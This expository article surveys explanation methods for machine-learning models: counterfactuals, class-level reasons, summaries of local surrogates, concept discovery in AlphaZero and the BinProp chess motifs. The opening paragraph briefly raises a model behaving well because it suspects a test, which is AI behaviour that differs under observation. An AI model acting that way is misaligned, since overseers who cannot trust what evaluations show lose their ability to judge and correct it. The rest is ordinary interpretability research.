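Anyone who can query a model can run the proposed edit instead of relying on the model's self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with an investigator model that ran 5 to 15 experiments on each surprising behaviour, for about $1 to $2. The investigator doesn't need to predict the other model correctly, because the experiments show which edits change the output. The results are still weak counterfactuals, because a smaller edit might do the same.

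Some explanations are harder to check this way, such as the claim that a model behaved well because it suspected a test. No simple edit to the input removes only the suspicion. Researchers would like to read the cause from the activations instead, but three tools for doing so didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when Karvonen and colleagues checked one of the tools, they found that its descriptions explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

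## How can single contrasts be turned into a general concept?

A hundred counterfactuals for a hundred back-rank mates would still be only a list of cases. To turn them into a concept, someone has to state a rule that covers them and test it on new cases, including some that almost fit. Researchers have tried parts of this using logic, summaries of many explanations and, in board games, comparisons of good and bad continuations.

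### Explaining a whole class

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper define counterfactuals for whole classes of inputs as well as for single inputs. Their example is a model that suggests an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
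| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

They start from nine axioms, properties that someone might want an explanation method to have, and prove that some of them conflict. For example, no method can explain every input, never give an empty explanation, and use only values that all inputs with the same output share. All the "beach" inputs are hot, but the two "mountain" inputs have neither a temperature nor an activity in common, so a method restricted to shared values would have to give them an empty explanation or none at all.

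The axioms lead to five types of explanation. The "sceptical" types guarantee a different output, while the "credulous" type only shows that one changed input has a different output.

| Type | Scope | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary reason | global | Without these values, the model never gives this output | Without hot weather, never "beach" |
| Sufficient reason | global | With these values, the model never gives this output | With a friend who likes reading, never "mountain" |
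| Sceptical necessary reason | local | Changing exactly these values always changes the output, whatever the new values are | Mild and climbing: any other temperature rules out "mountain" |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | local | The input lacks these values, and they never occur with its output | Mild and climbing: hot weather never goes with "mountain" |
| Credulous sufficient reason | local | Giving this input these values changes its output, but they may occur with that output elsewhere | Freezing and reading: skiing changes "cinema" to "mountain" |

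According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing methods, including those that search for the closest counterfactual, give credulous sufficient reasons. The last row of the table shows that such a reason may not hold for other inputs. Skiing changes the output on a freezing day, but on a mild day the model predicts the cinema for a skier.

Global reasons can distinguish the two rules that shared all their closest counterfactuals for the input 111. Under "all three are true", each feature is a necessary reason for acceptance. Under "an odd number are true", no value is necessary, and the only sufficient reasons against acceptance are the four rejected inputs themselves. The global explanation of this rule is therefore a list of cases, because the available terms don't include "odd". The back-rank mate has the same problem, since no square has the same contents in every such mate.

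Global reasons also take a lot of computation to check. Suppose the model is a logical formula over n yes-or-no features. A computer can check a credulous sufficient reason by evaluating the formula on the changed input, but to check a global reason of either type, it has to rule out exceptions among as many as 2ⁿ inputs. Amgoud and Cooper prove that checking a global reason is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding a global reason is NP-hard. A logic solver can find one in at most n runs, but each run may take exponential time.

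### Summarising many local explanations

It takes less work to explain many inputs and then look for a small set of explanations that represents them all. *GCFX* (2026) does this for models that classify graphs. It starts with a pool of counterfactual graphs, repeatedly selects the one that accounts for the most inputs not yet covered, and stops after a chosen number of selections.

Other methods look for one change that works for everybody in a class. *CEL* reports tests suggesting that a single change is often not enough. Global methods such as AReS suffered a "validity collapse", meaning that their changes often failed to produce the requested output. GLANCE, which finds a separate change for each subgroup, was about as valid as methods that explain one input at a time. However, its counterfactuals for people at the edge of a subgroup could be unlike most real data.

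Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, summarise local surrogate models instead of counterfactuals. A local surrogate is a simple model, such as a linear formula, that imitates the original model near one input. The procedure starts with, for example, 500 surrogates and measures the error of each one on every input in the data. The coverage of a set of surrogates S is

C(S, ε) = the share of inputs for which at least one surrogate in S has an error of at most ε

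The computer repeatedly adds the surrogate that increases coverage most. The resulting set has at least 63% of the best possible coverage for a set of its size. A second version also selects for low average error.

Across 12 datasets, five surrogates often approximated the original model about as well as the full set of 500. In one case, four surrogates summarised how a random forest distinguishes particle jets produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. The surrogates were consistent with physical theory, for instance in treating wider jets as more likely to come from gluons.

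The summary leaves out some inputs, because the small set may contain no surrogate that fits them. It also doesn't include a rule for choosing a surrogate for a new input. Seppäläinen and colleagues used the one assigned to the most similar training input, and they acknowledge that their selection ignores how the inputs assigned to each surrogate are distributed. A bank's summary might therefore contain one formula dominated by income and another dominated by debts, without showing which applicants each formula covers.

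A large collection of local explanations isn't necessarily better than a single global one. On an income dataset, one linear formula applied to everyone matched the model's predictions on new inputs better than the full sets of local surrogates did, although it fitted only about 60% of the training inputs within the error limit.

### Comparing plans inside AlphaZero

Summaries of this kind use only the terms of the original explanations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that people might not yet have a word for. Their method needs no labels, unlike the probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, which needed examples of a concept chosen in advance.

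For a given position, Schut and colleagues take the continuation that AlphaZero's search prefers and an inferior one from the same search. They assume that a concept makes the difference, and that it corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one layer. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse continuation, the computer solves

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

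The conditions require the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the better continuation as in the worse one. As with the earlier probes, minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favours a direction that uses few activations. Because v = 0 also satisfies the conditions, a working version must exclude it, for example by requiring a positive gap. If the better plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality reverses.

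Because a layer has thousands of activations, a vast number of directions could separate one pair of continuations. To narrow these down, the researchers add inferior continuations that branch off after one or more good moves. They also ignore pairs with nearly equal evaluations, where AlphaZero's preference may be arbitrary. They use only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves, because those positions probably involve something the program learned late in training.

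### Filtering the candidates

Many of the resulting directions represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn each candidate from examples:

1. Find other positions where the same direction v separates the better continuation from a worse one. These serve as examples of the concept.
2. Choose a student, the latest earlier copy of AlphaZero that agrees with the final network's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the examples.
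3. Train the student to imitate the final network's move probabilities on some of the examples.
4. Measure how often it agrees with the final network on the rest, and compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts shown in the paper, the student took 50 passes through a small set of examples to reach a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

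The next filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection of activations. They kept a concept only if a combination of AlphaZero's directions reproduced it more accurately than the same number of human ones, no matter how many were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters. "Novel" here means less typical of human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so a grandmaster might still recognise the idea.

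An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also tested whether such directions affect AlphaZero's play. The researchers found directions for strategic themes already named by people and shifted the network's activations towards them. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes, and the most accurate directions gave the largest gains. This is evidence that the network uses what these directions represent, but the researchers did not run this test on the newly discovered concepts.

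### Can grandmasters learn the concepts?

Four grandmasters took part in the final test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results are anonymous:

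| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because any set of whole-puzzle changes that matches these counts and this average would give at least 0.32. The average gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published error suggests.

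The design also leaves other explanations open. No control group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may have just learned to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think players of this strength are less susceptible to it. Puzzles varied in difficulty, and each grandmaster studied different concepts. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a failure. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

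In a puzzle for one of the concepts the method produces, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provokes Black into attacking it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. The detour matters later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better with the pawn on h6, because it leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be lost in the same position with the pawn still on its original square.

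This contrast explains the bishop move, but not what the puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. Another puzzle in the set involves pushing a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's, but they admit that the exact connection isn't clear. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The method therefore produces a direction and a set of examples, and people still have to work out the rule themselves.

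### Testing a stated rule on near misses

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) instead require an explicit rule, which they call a motif. They write each motif as a short program that returns True or False for any board, and they test whether it explains why one move is better than another.

For each of 100 positions from master games, they choose Stockfish 18's best move, which gives a modest advantage, and a weaker move that doesn't. Stockfish then plays several continuations from both. The researchers keep only quiet positions, where neither king is in check and no piece is obviously about to be lost. They sort these into three groups:

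- **Positives** follow the best move and keep the advantage.
- **Negatives** follow the weaker move.
- **Nearby negatives** follow the best move and the same continuation as a positive, until one weaker move near the end loses the advantage.

A language model receives four positives and four negatives and proposes motifs. The researchers then run each motif on eight new positions from each group. A motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies, so high accuracy on some groups can't offset low accuracy on another.

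In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of the positive continuations and false of the negative ones. The pawn is not the reason for the advantage, though, because in a nearby negative the advantage has gone and the pawn is still on d6.

For the back-rank mate, a test like this would disprove the rule that Re8 is mate whenever Black has a pawn on g7, because adding the black rook on a8 prevents the mate even though the pawn is still there. A single counterfactual can suggest such a rule but can't test it. Press and Golubev's test adds new cases and uses Stockfish's evaluations to identify the near misses, regardless of the rule the model proposes.

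When Press and Golubev asked eight language models for motifs directly, the average score was 7.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2%, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 17.3%. Many of the motifs only described where pieces stood. One of Fable 5's required White's queen to be on d1 and Black's on a5, which was true of every nearby negative. A few were much better. One from GPT-5.5, which required an advanced white bishop to attack a square next to Black's king, scored 87.5%.

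### Building a library of motifs

BinProp, Press and Golubev's own method, has a language model develop general motifs before it explains any particular move. It uses 200,000 positions from strong players' online games. In half of them the player to move is clearly better, and in the other half clearly worse. The following loop runs 100 times:

1. The model proposes a motif f that works for both White and Black.
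2. A program computes Δ(f), the share of winning positions where f is true minus the share of losing positions where it is true.
3. The program keeps f if Δ(f) is above one percentage point and f doesn't overlap too much with an existing motif. If it does overlap, it replaces the old motif only if its Δ is higher.
4. If the program rejects f, the model receives the reason, often with positions where f went wrong.

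The motif "the player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. Another motif is that the opponent has a bad piece, such as a bishop trapped behind its own pawns.

To explain a move, BinProp checks how well each motif separates the four positives from the four negatives. It multiplies this fit by Δ and selects the three motifs with the highest products. A language model then puts these motifs into words.

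Every model improved. Fable 5 rose from 3.1% to 29.6%, the highest score, and the average rose from 7.9% to 23.5%. Both are still below the 35% or so that random answers would average, given that the score is the lowest of three accuracies and random answers would make each vary around 50%. Motifs can score below that because their mistakes aren't random. A motif that is true of a good position is often also true of the nearly identical bad one. The score is therefore more useful for comparing explanations than for judging whether one is reliable.

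Using the test answers to pick the best motif for each position from all eight models' libraries would have raised the score to 66%, so much of the difficulty may lie in choosing the right motif. It is less clear how much each part of the loop helps. In shorter runs, three of the four strongest models did better when they proposed motifs without feedback, though each result came from a single run.

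Winston's program built its definition of an arch from near misses, whereas BinProp's loop compares large sets of unrelated positions. Press and Golubev use nearby negatives only for the test, so we don't yet know whether showing them to the model during discovery would help.

The method also worked in other games. In Go, where KataGo supplied the evaluations, all eight models improved, and Fable 5 rose from 15.9% to 31.4%. All eight also improved in shogi. In draughts, seven improved, but Fable 5 fell from 35.5% to 24.1%.

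### Good motifs and the engine's reasons

Fifteen titled chess players compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting, without knowing which was which. They chose BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%. The interval includes 50%, so the study doesn't establish a preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. On questions where all the players agreed, they chose BinProp's 74.6% of the time, but there were only 71 such choices and the interval again included 50%.

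A second check supports the near-miss test. Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators, each from a set of ten motifs, and measured how often each one chose the same continuation as Stockfish when given two. Evaluators built from sets with higher average scores made the same choice more often (a correlation of 0.66). Motifs that pass the test therefore seem to contain more useful chess knowledge.

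The resulting concepts need not be the ones the engine uses. Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well an idea separates favourable from unfavourable positions, not whether it reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp uses Stockfish's evaluations and continuations without examining its network. As with probes, a motif may only correlate with what the network responds to. Stockfish also evaluates millions of positions per second, so it may choose a move because of one specific line that no general motif describes.

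Explanations based on a network's activations can also score poorly. Press and Golubev tested an earlier method that uses probes on Leela's network to select relevant concepts for a written commentary. With Fable 5 writing the commentary, the method scored 5.1%.

To combine the two approaches, a researcher could train a probe to detect a BinProp motif in a network's activations, then edit those activations, as in the Othello experiments, to test whether the network uses the motif.
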